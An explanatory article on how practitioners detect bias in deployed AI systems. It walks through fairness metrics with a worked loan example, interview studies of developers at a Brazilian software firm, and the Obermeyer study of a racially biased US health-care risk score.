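# How practitioners detect bias in deployed AI systems

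## What bias in a deployed system is and how it is measured

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is biased when it systematically treats or serves groups of people differently in a way that puts some of them at an unjustified disadvantage. The system may be a model that scores loan applicants, a program that matches faces, or a chatbot. The groups are usually defined by a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability on which the law or ethics forbids discrimination. A deployed system is one already in use on real people, and the practitioners who look for bias in it build, test, buy or run it as part of their job.

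Under that definition, one wrongly refused loan is a mistake, while a pattern of wrong refusals in one group may be bias. Whether a difference is "unjustified" is harder to judge than whether it is "systematic", because statistics can show a difference but not whether it is justified. According to *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025), software engineering has no universally accepted definition of fairness, and how large a gap must be to count as a violation depends heavily on context. So practitioners have to decide what kind of harm to look for, and in whom, before calculating anything.

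### Different faults under one name

A speech-to-text program that garbles one accent more than another works worse for some of its users, even if it withholds nothing from anybody. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a guide to the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, calls this kind of problem a quality-of-service harm and gives examples from face recognition, document search and product recommendation.

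An allocation harm concerns how a system extends or withholds opportunities, resources or information. Fairlearn's *Performing a Fairness Assessment* gives hiring, student admissions and loans as examples. A hiring model that recommends women less often than men may cause this harm even if it is equally accurate for both.

A system can also accurately predict the wrong thing. Police forces want to forecast crime, but their records show arrests, and many crimes never lead to one. Arrests then serve as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for another. A model built on arrest records might forecast arrests accurately in every neighbourhood and still send officers back to wherever they made most arrests before. Checking its error rates against those records would not reveal the fault, because the records have the same fault. Fairlearn discusses this as a problem of construct validity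 and traces many harms to the step where people turn a real-world problem into a machine-learning task. Sometimes the proxy fits the organisation's aim perfectly, and people object to the aim itself.

### One loan model, two groups

Suppose a bank uses a model to approve or refuse loans and, unrealistically, knows which applicants would repay. Whether an applicant would repay is the ground truth, the real outcome used to check the model's output. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants. In group A, 600 would repay, and the model approves 480 of them. The other 400 would not repay, and the model approves 80 of them. In group B, 400 would repay, and the model approves 280 of them. The other 600 would not repay, and the model approves 90 of them.

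| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right decisions ÷ all applicants | 800/1,000 = 80% | 790/1,000 = 79% |
| Selection rate | approvals ÷ all applicants | 560/1,000 = 56% | 370/1,000 = 37% |
| False negative rate | refusals of people who would repay ÷ all who would repay | 120/600 = 20% | 120/400 = 30% |
| False positive rate | approvals of people who would not repay ÷ all who would not repay | 80/400 = 20% | 90/600 = 15% |
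| Precision | approvals of people who would repay ÷ all approvals | 480/560 = 86% | 280/370 = 76% |

The model's accuracy is almost the same for each group, but the measures in the remaining rows differ more. These differences are visible only because each measure is reported separately for each group, a practice known as disaggregation.

The selection rate is the share of a group that the system approves, recommends or flags. Practitioners can compare two groups by subtracting one rate from the other, which gives 19 percentage points here, or by dividing one by the other. New York City's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* defines the impact ratio as a category's selection rate divided by that of the most selected category. For group B that is 37 ÷ 56, or about 0.66. For tools that produce scores instead of choices, the definition uses a scoring rate in place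 of the selection rate.

A low impact ratio does not show what caused the gap in selection rates. Here, part of the gap exists because fewer people in group B would repay. If the model made errors at the same rates in group B as in group A, it would approve 320 of the 400 people in group B who would repay and 120 of the 600 who would not, a selection rate of 44%. That would still leave a gap of 12 points. The other 7 points come from the model's different error rates in the two groups. This calculation can't determine whether the 12-point gap is fair, since the difference in repayment may itself result from past injustice.

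The false negative rate is the share of people who should be selected but are not. The model refuses 120 creditworthy people in each group, but group B has fewer creditworthy people, so its false negative rate is 30%, compared with 20% for group A. A count of wrongly refused applicants would not show this difference.

False positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because the same bad loans enter both. The formulas in *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) help to distinguish them. If D = 1 means approval and Y = 1 means repayment, the false positive rate within each group is P(D = 1 | Y = 0), the chance of approval for somebody who would not repay. Precision is P(Y = 1 | D = 1), the chance of repayment for somebody whom the model approves. In the loan example, a critic of the bank could cite the false negative rate and call the model too harsh on group B. The bank could answer that 24%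 of its loans to group B go bad, against 14% in group A, so the model is if anything too lenient on group B. Both calculations are correct, and some such conflict is usually unavoidable when groups differ in their real outcome rates.

Many models give a score and leave the decision to a person or a cut-off. Calibration means that the same score corresponds to the same real outcome rate in every group. Say the bank's model gives 100 people in each group a score of 70 out of 100, and 70 of them repay in group A but only 60 in group B. The same score then corresponds to a different chance of repayment in each group. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the usual objection to this, that people with the same predicted risk face different true risks, so decisions based on the score have a weaker justification for one group. A loan officer who notices the discrepancy also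 has a reason to start treating the groups differently by hand. Even with a perfectly calibrated score, precision will differ between groups if most approved applicants in one group score just above the cut-off and those in the other score far above it.

Accuracy can hide differences between groups in real data, as it did in the invented bank. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained models on surgery records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs to predict complications within 30 days. On the initial test cases, their pneumonia model was 9 percentage points more accurate for women than for men, but the share of true pneumonia cases it caught was about 18 points lower for women. This can happen because few patients get pneumonia, so accuracy mostly reflects correct predictions of no pneumonia. The 18-point gap is a rough estimate (confidence interval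 about 1 to 34) because women made up under 8% of the surgical cases that year.

### When selection is the harm

In lending, a false negative hurts applicants most directly because it denies them a loan they want, while the bank bears much of the cost of a false positive. In a search for welfare fraud, a false positive hurts the claimant, who is investigated despite being honest, and a false negative is a fraud that the agency misses. Similarly, a false positive in a police face search puts an innocent person's picture in front of an officer. But when a hospital flags patients to offer them extra care, the patients harmed are those the model misses.

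The same caution applies to the impact ratio, which divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. In lending, the most selected group is the one that fares best, but in fraud control it is the one under most suspicion.

By convention, "positive" usually refers to whatever the system selects or flags. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of software that warns colleges about students at risk of failing, instead uses "predicted successful" as the positive class. A false positive in that study is a struggling student who is predicted to succeed and therefore gets no help. A false negative is a successful student who is marked as at risk, takes up a scarce advising slot and may suffer stigma. Under the more common convention the two labels would swap, so readers of a fairness audit need to know what "positive" means in it before they look at the numbers.

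### Testing before release and observing in use

Before release, a tester typically has a fixed set of cases with known answers and can immediately fill in a table like the bank's. Observing a system in use is messier, but it covers the people the system actually affects. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) compiled the difficulties of monitoring for the US standards agency NIST, drawing on three workshops and 87 papers. They argue that controlled tests cannot account for the dynamics of real use. Workshop participants also wanted to know who was using a system, since the stakes change if the users are children or doctors.

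The people and the data also change over time, which practitioners call drift. Davis and colleagues trained models on surgeries from 2013 and checked them every quarter from 2014 to 2023, on more than 1.5 million further surgeries. In the models they did not update, the accuracy gap between women and men widened for all three outcomes: death, readmission and pneumonia. Accuracy in predicting pneumonia fell for both Black and White patients, but faster for Black patients.

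They also ran versions that they recalibrated whenever calibration worsened for the patient population as a whole. Recalibration returned the gap between the sexes in the readmission model to near its original size, but did not close the racial gap that had opened in the pneumonia model. In the pneumonia model without recalibration, calibration for women and men became more similar during the same years in which their accuracy grew further apart, so a hospital that tracked only calibration would have recorded an improvement in fairness.

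De Souza Santos and colleagues list monitoring as the last of eight steps in fairness testing, but existing tools support it only partly. According to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026), the open-source toolkits AIF360 and Fairlearn give only a snapshot of a model's fairness, and none of the seven monitoring tests in a 28-test checklist for production readiness covers fairness. Amazon's SageMaker Clarify does recompute bias measures on successive windows of live data, and it raises an alert when a window's confidence interval falls outside an allowed range. This check can miss a small but persistent gap, so the 2026 paper proposes adding up small excesses from one window to the next.

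All of this assumes that the true outcome becomes known. Rao and colleagues report that ground truth after deployment is often late, costly or entirely unavailable. In lending, part of it is never available, because a bank sees repayment only from people it lent to. The bank in the example could calculate its selection rates immediately and its precision once the loans had ended. It could not calculate the false negative rate, because its records don't distinguish the 120 creditworthy people it refused in each group from everyone else it refused.

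Using only the approved applicants makes matters worse, because the model approved 100% of the good payers in that sample in both groups. The gap is therefore zero, however unfair the refusals were. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that this always happens. Their remedy starts with a second model that predicts the missing outcomes, which introduces its own errors. Suppose that it overestimates repayment among refused applicants by 10 points in both groups. The bank refuses 44% of group A and 63% of group B, so this adds 4.4 points to the estimated share of good payers in A and 6.3 points in B. If the true share is 20 points higher in A, the estimated difference is only 18.1 points. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore limit the predictor's error as well as the gap that the bank can observe.

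### Where practitioners look, and what they need

Practitioners notice bias in three main ways: they compare outputs with reality, compare results between groups, and examine the training data. These categories come from interviews with developers in *Preliminary Insights on Industry Practices for Addressing Fairness Debt* (de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2024).

Comparing outputs with reality requires ground truth, preferably from outside the process being examined. For example, arrest records are a poor check on a model trained on them.

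Comparing groups requires knowing who belongs to which. Selection rates are the easiest measure to compute on a live system because they require only group membership, whereas error rates also require outcomes. Where an organisation has no record of race or sex, it may estimate membership from a proxy such as a surname. It may also run a paired test, changing only a sign of group membership, such as a name, and comparing the outputs. Some groups may also be too small to track over time. Even with 1.7 million surgeries, Davis and colleagues had too few patients outside the Black and White groups to follow them quarter by quarter.

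A training-data audit examines who and what is in the data, how it is labelled and what is associated with whom. A model can be racially biased even if its data has no column for race, because many weak signals can jointly reveal race, and groups may differ in other ways that affect the outcome. Davis and colleagues gave their models no information on race or ethnicity, and a racial gap still appeared. Above all, an audit needs access to the training data. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise on a related problem, in which several teams tried to uncover an objective hidden in a model. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. An organisation that buys a finished model from a vendor often can't see the training data either.

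## Four AI projects at a Brazilian software company: how developers notice bias

The developers who described the three main ways of noticing bias to de Souza Santos and colleagues worked on four AI projects at one unnamed Brazilian software company. The company has about 1,200 employees, more than 70% of them in software development, and its clients include finance, telecommunications and government organizations.

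One team was building a mobile translator that turns Brazilian Sign Language into Portuguese text. Much of its work was assembling a video dataset of people signing. Another team worked with a cosmetics company on a face-recognition system. Its prototype finds the outline of a person's lips and guides a robotic lipstick applicator, for people who find it hard to apply lipstick by hand because of a motor or visual impairment. A third project tested large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in education. The fourth made predictive models and "digital twins", which are computer models of physical equipment, for a state-controlled oil and gas company. Contracts prevent the researchers from giving more detail about the education and oil projects.

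It is easy to imagine the translator or the lipstick applicator failing some people, such as those with darker skin or those whose hands move differently because of a disability. The oil project hardly concerns people, so its developers had few chances to see the system work worse for one group than another.

### One set of interviews, three papers

The group published its first results in 2024 and a paper on testing in 2025. De Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola (2026), in *Bias Smells in AI Software Development*, give the fullest account of the company and look for early warnings of bias. All three papers rest on interviews held at this one company between 1 June and 5 July 2024, so a finding that appears in all three counts as evidence only once.

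The two earlier papers report 22 interviewees, and the 2026 paper reports 25. However, the 2025 paper says its two participants with a disability made up 8% of the group, which matches a total of 25 rather than 22. By the 2026 count, ten interviewees were data scientists and the rest were designers, testers, programmers, researchers and a manager. Twenty of the 25 were white. The researchers first recruited whoever was available, then asked them to suggest colleagues, and finally invited people with experience or backgrounds that the group still lacked.

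Most interviews lasted about half an hour or less. The researchers labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes, a standard way of analysing interviews. For the 2025 paper, de Souza Santos and colleagues used GPT-4 Omni, an OpenAI language model, to extract the relevant quotations, then checked a random 20% against the transcripts. This check can catch garbled or invented quotations, but not relevant remarks that the model left out.

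### Four signs of bias

In the 2024 paper, de Souza Santos and colleagues list four signs by which the developers recognised bias.

One interviewee described bias as an answer that "really doesn't match reality", and another said that the model answered according to its training data instead. "Reality" here seems to mean what the developer knew or expected, since neither interviewee mentions checking answers against a record of true outcomes. Relying on this knowledge may be enough for a sign-language translator, because anyone who knows the language can see whether a translation is right. But the developer still has to ask whether the system misreads some people more than others.

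**Uneven performance across groups.** A developer told the researchers that the team saw why diversity mattered when its model "only recognized actions performed by white people". The researchers do not say which project this was, though the sign-language translator seems the most likely. This is the clearest case of bias in the study because it identifies which people the model worked for and which it didn't. But it is only an anecdote, and the researchers do not report how many people tried the model, how often it failed or whether a later version did better.

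**Dependence on biased training data.** One interviewee's team noticed that "certain outcomes were repeatedly skewed" and then audited the training data to find out why. Developers can also audit the data before there are any outputs, by counting how many people from each group it includes. They may not be able to correct an imbalance they find, though. Another interviewee said that the team tried to balance its data but did not always have balanced data to use.

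**Odd behaviour in testing.** Developers also suspected bias when a model did well in some test scenarios and badly in others. "Diversifying the test dataset is key," one said. This sign overlaps with the others, since a test shows either a wrong output or an uneven result, and that may be why the paper's abstract mentions only three signs. The advice about test data is still sound, because the model that recognised only white people would have passed if its team had tested it only on white people.

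### How the teams test

For the testing study, de Souza Santos and colleagues first approached the company's software testers, but widened the study after finding that data scientists, programmers and designers also checked for bias. Data scientists mostly ran the tests and adjusted the models, so the people who built a model often decided whether it was fair. Testers helped define the test scenarios.

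The teams checked whether a system worked for different people, for example by trying it with people of several skin tones or with reduced mobility. They also checked whether a model gave stable results on data it had not seen before, and whether the training data were balanced. Only the first check tests directly for differences between groups, because a model can give stable results that are always worse for one group.

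The word "balance" is also ambiguous. Several interviewees spoke of balancing classes, meaning the categories a model chooses between, such as the signs of a sign language. Suppose a dataset holds 200 clips of each of 50 signs, and every signer is white. A developer who counts clips per sign will find the dataset perfectly balanced, although it isn't balanced by skin colour.

Some teams repeatedly tested their systems, collected user feedback and made adjustments. Others altered their images, changing people's shirts, positions or hand features, or produced artificial images with different lighting. Altered images could be used for paired tests, but the interviewee who described them used them to mitigate bias, which suggests that they were used for training. These accounts don't clearly separate detecting bias from fixing it, and it is hard to tell whether an altered image ever revealed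 a fault.

Developers also relied on accuracy, precision and recall (the share of true cases that a model finds). One said the team used these metrics to make sure there were "no apparent biases", but did not mention calculating them separately for each group.

De Souza Santos and colleagues call most of this testing ad hoc because the teams improvised it without formal guidelines. One drawback is that results from two projects, or from two versions of the same system, are comparable only if the tests were the same.

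The teams mostly did not check for large changes in the data. One developer had not thoroughly tested how the model would react to "large lighting variations", and another said that the team did not always examine drift. This is a serious gap for software that runs on a phone. If poor light hides more detail on dark hands than on light ones, a translator that works equally well for both groups in a bright room could work less well for people with dark hands in a dim one, and a test in the bright room would not show the difference.

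### Fairness debt and "bias smells"

Programmers use the term technical debt for the extra work that a time-saving shortcut creates later. A code smell is a visible hint that this debt is building up, such as the same lines copied into several places. De Souza Santos and several co-authors had already extended the idea to bias with the term fairness debt, which arises when a decision about design, data or management brings a short-term gain but makes unfairness harder and more expensive to correct later. Much of the harm falls on people outside the company, who had no part in the decision.

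In the 2026 paper, de Souza Santos and colleagues add six "bias smells", hints that fairness debt may be building up.

| Bias smell | What happens | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Context oversimplification | Developers train the model on a simpler world than the one it will meet | Images of people against a plain background that contrasts with their skin and clothes |
| Dataset imbalance | The data contain far fewer examples of some classes or groups | A model with 90% accuracy that gets an entire class wrong |
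| Metrics inadequacies | Developers judge the model by one overall figure | A model that looks perfect on accuracy and then fails in use |
| Ad hoc testing | Developers test without a plan, or on data too close to the training data | A test on the training data itself, which measures memorisation |
| Individual diversity unawareness | Developers assume that users are all alike | An engineer who labels data according to personal perception |
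| Homogeneous team composition | Team members have similar backgrounds and experience | A computer-vision team without Black or Indigenous members |

The plain background shows how a smell might turn into bias. It makes training easier because the model can easily pick out the person. The interviewee who described it said the system would not yet work on people in a crowded shopping mall. If the background suited some skin tones better than others, accuracy in the mall might also drop more for some skin tones than for others. By then, the team would have to film new people in new places to correct it.

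The 90% figure shows the same problem with relying on accuracy as the pneumonia predictions for US veterans. If 900 of 1,000 test clips show one sign, a model that always answers with that sign is right 90% of the time but never recognises any other sign.

De Souza Santos and colleagues stress that a smell is only a reason to investigate. The data behind the oil company's models may be imbalanced without harming anyone, and a diverse team with a careful test plan can still release a biased system. The researchers did not measure whether projects with more smells produce more bias, and they describe the list as preliminary.

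Besides the interviews, one researcher followed two of the company's Slack discussion groups, with 77 and 30 members, during three periods between June 2024 and February 2026. The team also studied test documents up to early 2026. These sources add less than they might seem to. The documents came from the oil project, where unfairness to people was least likely to come up. The Slack note that the paper quotes to illustrate poor metrics concerns efficiency, accuracy and AI's carbon footprint, and does not mention bias.

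The interviewers also supplied some of the vocabulary by defining algorithmic bias for the participants, reading out eight types and asking which ones they had seen. Two of the three authors had helped introduce the idea of fairness debt, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced their interpretation.

### Developers elsewhere

*Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos, 2025) covers a wider group of 26 practitioners, whose projects spanned 23 countries. The study shares an author with the Brazilian papers, so it is not fully independent of them.

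Some other practitioners had noticed bias in the same ways as the Brazilian interviewees. An engineer in Ecuador found that a model trained on US data kept making mistakes with Black people, because the faces in the dataset did not match those of Black Ecuadorians. Another practitioner gave a chatbot Christian and Muslim versions of the same query and judged it fair if the results were equal. This paired test is clearer than anything the Brazilian interviewees describe.

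Such checks were unusual. By one count in the paper, three of the 26 used explicit fairness metrics to compare groups directly, 11 relied on ordinary performance measures such as accuracy, and 12 did little or no evaluation of fairness. Another table gives the numbers as two, 16 and eight. One practitioner, discussing a Covid-19 dataset, said that a model was fair if its accuracy was above 80%.

An older study of one large technology company had similar findings. For *Designing Tools for Semi-Automated Detection of Machine Learning Biases*, Law, Du and colleagues (2020) interviewed 11 people who trained models there. Some relied on hunches and knowledge of their field to decide what to spot-check, and found this slow. When the researchers asked about biases, only four described a fairness problem, while seven described models that did badly on some part of the data for reasons unrelated to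 social groups, such as a marketing model that confused hobbyists with professionals.

In the best-known early study, Holstein and colleagues conducted 35 interviews and surveyed 267 practitioners in 2019. According to Boufaied and colleagues, the study found that researchers concentrated on algorithms and measures, while practitioners cared more about collecting better data and auditing systems with limited demographic information. Judging by these studies, the Brazilian company seems fairly typical, at least in how informally its developers checked for bias.

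### Why few teams use fairness toolkits

Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360 calculate measures such as selection rates and error rates for each group, which would save a team much of the work, but they barely appear in these interviews. One of the 26 practitioners in Boufaied and colleagues' study used Fairlearn to see how fairness traded off against accuracy, and another mentioned libraries from IBM and Microsoft as a way to deal with imbalanced data. Under "specific tools", the Brazilian interviewees described tools that would not show whether a system treats groups differently: models that generate artificial training images, and a GPT that looked for similarities between approved projects to make new registrations easier.

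Part of the reason is the toolkits. De Souza Santos and colleagues, citing an earlier study of fairness-testing tools, list steep learning curves, poor documentation, limited configuration options and irregular maintenance.

Developers would still need group data even with better software, and five of the 11 people in Law and colleagues' study had trouble getting it. One worked with videos that had no skin-type labels, so somebody would have had to watch and label them. Another, who divided customers into marketing segments, could have bought demographic data but worried about privacy. That person's team tried two suppliers, found through spot checks that much of the information was wrong, and decided not to pay millions of dollars for it.

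Users of a toolkit must also choose which measure to apply, but practitioners told Boufaied and colleagues that their teams had no clear definition of fairness or clear metrics. Selection and error rates are easier to apply to a model that approves or refuses loans than to one that writes paragraphs for students.

However, ten of the 11 practitioners whom Law and colleagues interviewed would have welcomed automatic detection of group biases, and nine wanted a tool that would trace a bias to its cause in the training data. One interviewee added that someone who knows the field would still have to judge whether a pattern was a bias.

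### What deadlines do

Several of the developers blamed time pressure. One told de Souza Santos and colleagues that the pressure to deliver quickly "impaired the critical analysis of the bias", and another said it had kept the team from investigating some problems in depth.

Boufaied and colleagues asked what happened when fairness competed with performance, usability or a deadline. Sixteen of the 26 participants left fairness out of the decision, six treated it as negotiable and four put it first, in some cases by extending the deadline. But when asked about the difficulties of applying fairness, only one mentioned lack of time. These results are compatible, because developers who never planned to check for bias would not see lack of time as an obstacle. One participant said that fairness would lose priority unless it was an explicit requirement of the product.

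Developers can also notice bias and still release the system to meet a deadline, so the release of a biased system doesn't show that they missed the problem. For the doctoral dissertation *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed AI practitioners in North America (nine according to the abstract, ten according to the table of participants). One said that even when people see a bias, "You can point it out, but must still deliver the product." In Boufaied and colleagues' study, a practitioner described delivering on time and telling the supervisor or customer which fairness problems remained.

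One of Malone-Gawu's interviewees described an exception. Their development process had "ethics gates", points in the schedule reserved for ethical review, so nobody had to find time for it at the end.

### Complaints and the press

Users may find biases that developers miss. Law and colleagues write that practitioners often stumble on problems only after deployment, but they do not count how often. The Brazilian papers do not report what share of problems is discovered through complaints or the press. At the Brazilian company, some developers used feedback from users to refine their models. De Souza Santos and colleagues also describe "crisis response", in which a team tells users about a problem found during or after release and says it is working on a solution.

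Complaints alone are a weak way to detect bias. If a user writes that the translator can't read their signing, the developer still has to find out whether it fails more often for people like them than for everyone else. That requires records of many users and some knowledge of which groups they belong to. Many people never complain. A user may delete an app that doesn't work for them, and someone turned down by a model may not know that a model was involved. Developers may also hear mainly from the client, such as the cosmetics company, and much less from the person in front of the applicator.

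Software can search large numbers of user reviews for complaints about unfairness, but not yet reliably. In a 2024 paper cited by Boufaied and colleagues, Sorathiya and Ginde reviewed 47 studies on finding ethical concerns in user reviews. They concluded that the methods were unreliable at detecting fairness problems and that developers lacked ways to turn the findings into software requirements.

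Journalists can sometimes find bias by comparing many people's results, which an individual cannot do with only their own. In 2016 the US news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and reported that it overestimated the risk for Black defendants compared with white ones. But reporters choose cases that matter to the public and for which they can get data, so famous examples are weak evidence of how often the press is the first to find a bias.

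### Who is on the team

Many of the Brazilian interviewees thought that a more varied team would notice more bias. One said that a lack of diversity had made some types of bias hard to identify. Another argued that without Black, Indigenous or LGBT colleagues, a team would need much more effort and money to understand what those groups needed. Malone-Gawu's interviewees gave similar advice, and one of them mentioned soap dispensers that do not detect darker skin. A mixed team could help in such a case, because a dark-skinned colleague who tried the prototype would find the fault within seconds.

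Having a colleague try the system would work less well for a hiring or lending model, where unfairness shows up only across hundreds of decisions. Even with a soap dispenser, one colleague's success does not show that it works for everyone with similar skin. None of these researchers compared what mixed and homogeneous teams found, so the evidence for the general claim about mixed teams consists of opinions.

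Bias may also be easier to notice for people who did not build the model. One of Malone-Gawu's interviewees said that developers trust their models because they built them, and that this trust makes faults harder to see. That would be a reason to give the Brazilian company's testers a larger part in checking for bias, whatever their backgrounds.

### What interviews can and cannot show

Interviews are a good way to learn why a team skipped a test or distrusted a dataset, which nobody could discover by examining the finished model. But they record what people say they do, and people can only report the biases they noticed. A team that catches one bias in ten might describe its work in much the same way as a team that catches nine.

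The findings also depend on who was interviewed. For *Navigating Fairness* (2024), Pant, Hoda and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who had all already dealt with a fairness problem at work, so the study can show how people handle such problems but not how common it is to notice them. The first call for volunteers brought in three people, and the other 19 came after the researchers offered a A$50 gift card. Boufaied and colleagues left fairness out of their recruitment messages to avoid attracting only people interested in it, and one interviewee said they were hearing of fairness for the first time.

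Interviewers can also change the answers. The practitioner with the Covid-19 dataset equated fairness with accuracy, so the researchers explained the difference and gave an example. The practitioner's later answers were better informed, but they may reflect that explanation rather than what the practitioner had been doing at work.

Researchers could test whether developers' checks work by giving several teams a model with a known bias and seeing which teams find it. They could also compare a team's assessment of its own system with results from the people who use it. For the model that recognised only white people, they would record its error rate for each skin tone before and after the team changed it.

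## A US health-care risk score: comparing predictions with patients' health

The Brazilian developers who compared outputs with reality relied mostly on their own knowledge of the world. Hospitals can make a better comparison because they keep records of how ill each patient turned out to be. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues used such records to check a commercial score that US health systems were using to choose patients for extra care. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score, even though the score was good at predicting what its developer had built it to predict.

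### What the score was for

A "high-risk care management" programme gives people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. The help is expensive, so health systems use software to decide who should get it. By industry estimates, such tools were scoring about 200 million people in the United States each year when the study came out.

The paper does not name the developer. The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their total medical costs in the next. The claims data included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital in the study automatically referred everyone scoring above the 97th percentile to its programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, it gave their primary care doctor background information and asked whether the programme might help.

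The health systems wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, and cost served as a proxy for need. It was a plausible proxy because sicker people generally receive more care, and insurers record what that care costs.

### The same score, but different health

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They used the race patients had reported to the hospital, and counted patients as White only if they reported no other race or ethnicity. All the patients had insurance. Many appeared in more than one year, so the data covered about 100,000 patient-years.

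The researchers compared the health of Black and White patients who had the same score, using the year for which the software had predicted their costs. Their main measure was the number of active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure. At the 97th percentile, where patients qualified automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions, 26% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients.

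A count of illnesses does not show how severe they are, so the researchers also compared blood pressure and laboratory results for diabetes, kidney failure, cholesterol and anaemia. At every level of the score, Black patients were less healthy than White patients on these measures too. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, which reflects blood sugar over recent months, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Using earlier trials and long-term studies, Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that differences of this size imply a 7.6% difference in mortality for blood pressure and a 30% difference for HbA1c.

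The researchers ran a simulation to estimate how many places in the programme the bias affected. They repeatedly swapped a White patient above the 97th percentile of risk scores with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients on either side of the cutoff were equally ill. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The simulation that produced the 46.5% figure ranks patients by illnesses recorded in the same year that the software was supposed to predict. No model has that information in advance, so 46.5% is not an estimate of what a better model would achieve. The models the researchers later trained produced a smaller change.

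### Why a check against cost found nothing

The natural first test of the score was to compare it with patients' costs, which the software predicted. Obermeyer and colleagues also ran this test, and the score passed.

| Comparison | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Share above the 97th percentile | about 4.5% | about 2.8% |
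| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The first two rows show that patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same regardless of race, so the score was well calibrated for cost. In an industry evaluation of the ten most widely used tools, including this one, the Society of Actuaries also judged accuracy by how well each tool predicted cost.

Comparing selection rates would have been even more misleading. Black patients in this hospital were sicker on average, with 1.9 active conditions against 1.2 for White patients, and the score did not select enough of them to reflect that. But they were still about 1.6 times as likely as White patients to qualify automatically, so an auditor who looked only at the impact ratio would have concluded that White patients were at a disadvantage. The shares in the third row follow from the sizes of the two groups and the 17.7%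 figure.

The bias arises because less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. The gap was $1,144 when the researchers held constant which illnesses the patients had.

Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,000 of care a year for a White patient but only $1,500 for an equally ill Black patient. A White patient with three conditions and a Black patient with four both cost $6,000, so a perfect cost model gives them the same score. If the hospital sets its cut-off at $12,000, a White patient reaches it with six conditions, while a Black patient needs eight. Improving the model's accuracy can't close this gap, because it already predicts cost perfectly.

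The study's data could not settle why Black patients cost less. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients, even when insured, have more trouble arranging transport, time off work and child care. They also point to distrust of the health system and to how doctors perceive Black patients. In one experiment they cite, Black patients took up more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor. Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which would fit a pattern of delayed care.

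### Changing the target

If the choice of target caused the gap, a different target should shrink it. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, again without race, and changed only what each one predicted. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted "avoidable" cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the top 3% of patients as ranked by each model, among patients not used in training.

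| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the selected group nearly doubles from the first model to the third. A hospital that compared the models only on accuracy could miss how much the choice matters, because each model does best on its own target but none does very badly on the others.

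The hospital doctors' review of referrals did not correct the score's bias, so it was no substitute for checking the score. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had drawn names at random among patients with similar scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It would have been 26.9% if the hospital had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level.

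After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the developer, which repeated it on its own national data covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. The developer also found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same scores, with 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total. Together, they then changed what the algorithm predicted from future cost to an index combining health and cost, while keeping the developer's data, inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

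This is good evidence that the researchers had found the right cause, because only the target changed. The size of the improvement is less certain. The new target included health, and the researchers judged the result by a measure of health, so some of the gain came from the overlap between the two. Blood tests would have been a stricter measure. The 84% also comes from a trial on existing data, not from patients whom a hospital selected with the new score, since the paper describes putting a corrected score into use as a goal.

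### Illness that nobody recorded

Comparing risk scores with patients' health requires accurate health records. The count of chronic conditions comes from diagnosis codes, and patients get a code only if they see a clinician who diagnoses the condition. In this hospital, Black patients had fewer outpatient visits a year than White patients (4.3 against 4.9) despite being sicker. If doctors missed more of Black patients' illnesses as a result, the real gap in health was larger than the measured one.

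In other cases, missing diagnoses could hide a bias completely or reverse it. Suppose that in each of two groups, 50 of every 100 patients with a certain score have diabetes, but doctors have diagnosed 45 of them in group A and only 35 in group B. Group B would look healthier in the records, and a developer who corrected for this apparent difference would take places away from group B patients who are just as ill.

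Models trained to predict a diagnosis can have the same weakness. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (2022) describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These have little to do with strokes but are signs that a person uses a lot of health care, so such a model may work less well for people who rarely see a doctor.

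Blood tests depend less on a doctor's judgement, but somebody still has to order them. Hospital records also don't cover people who never come to the hospital. All the patients in the 2019 study had insurance and were enrolled in primary care, so the study cannot show how the score would rate people without either.

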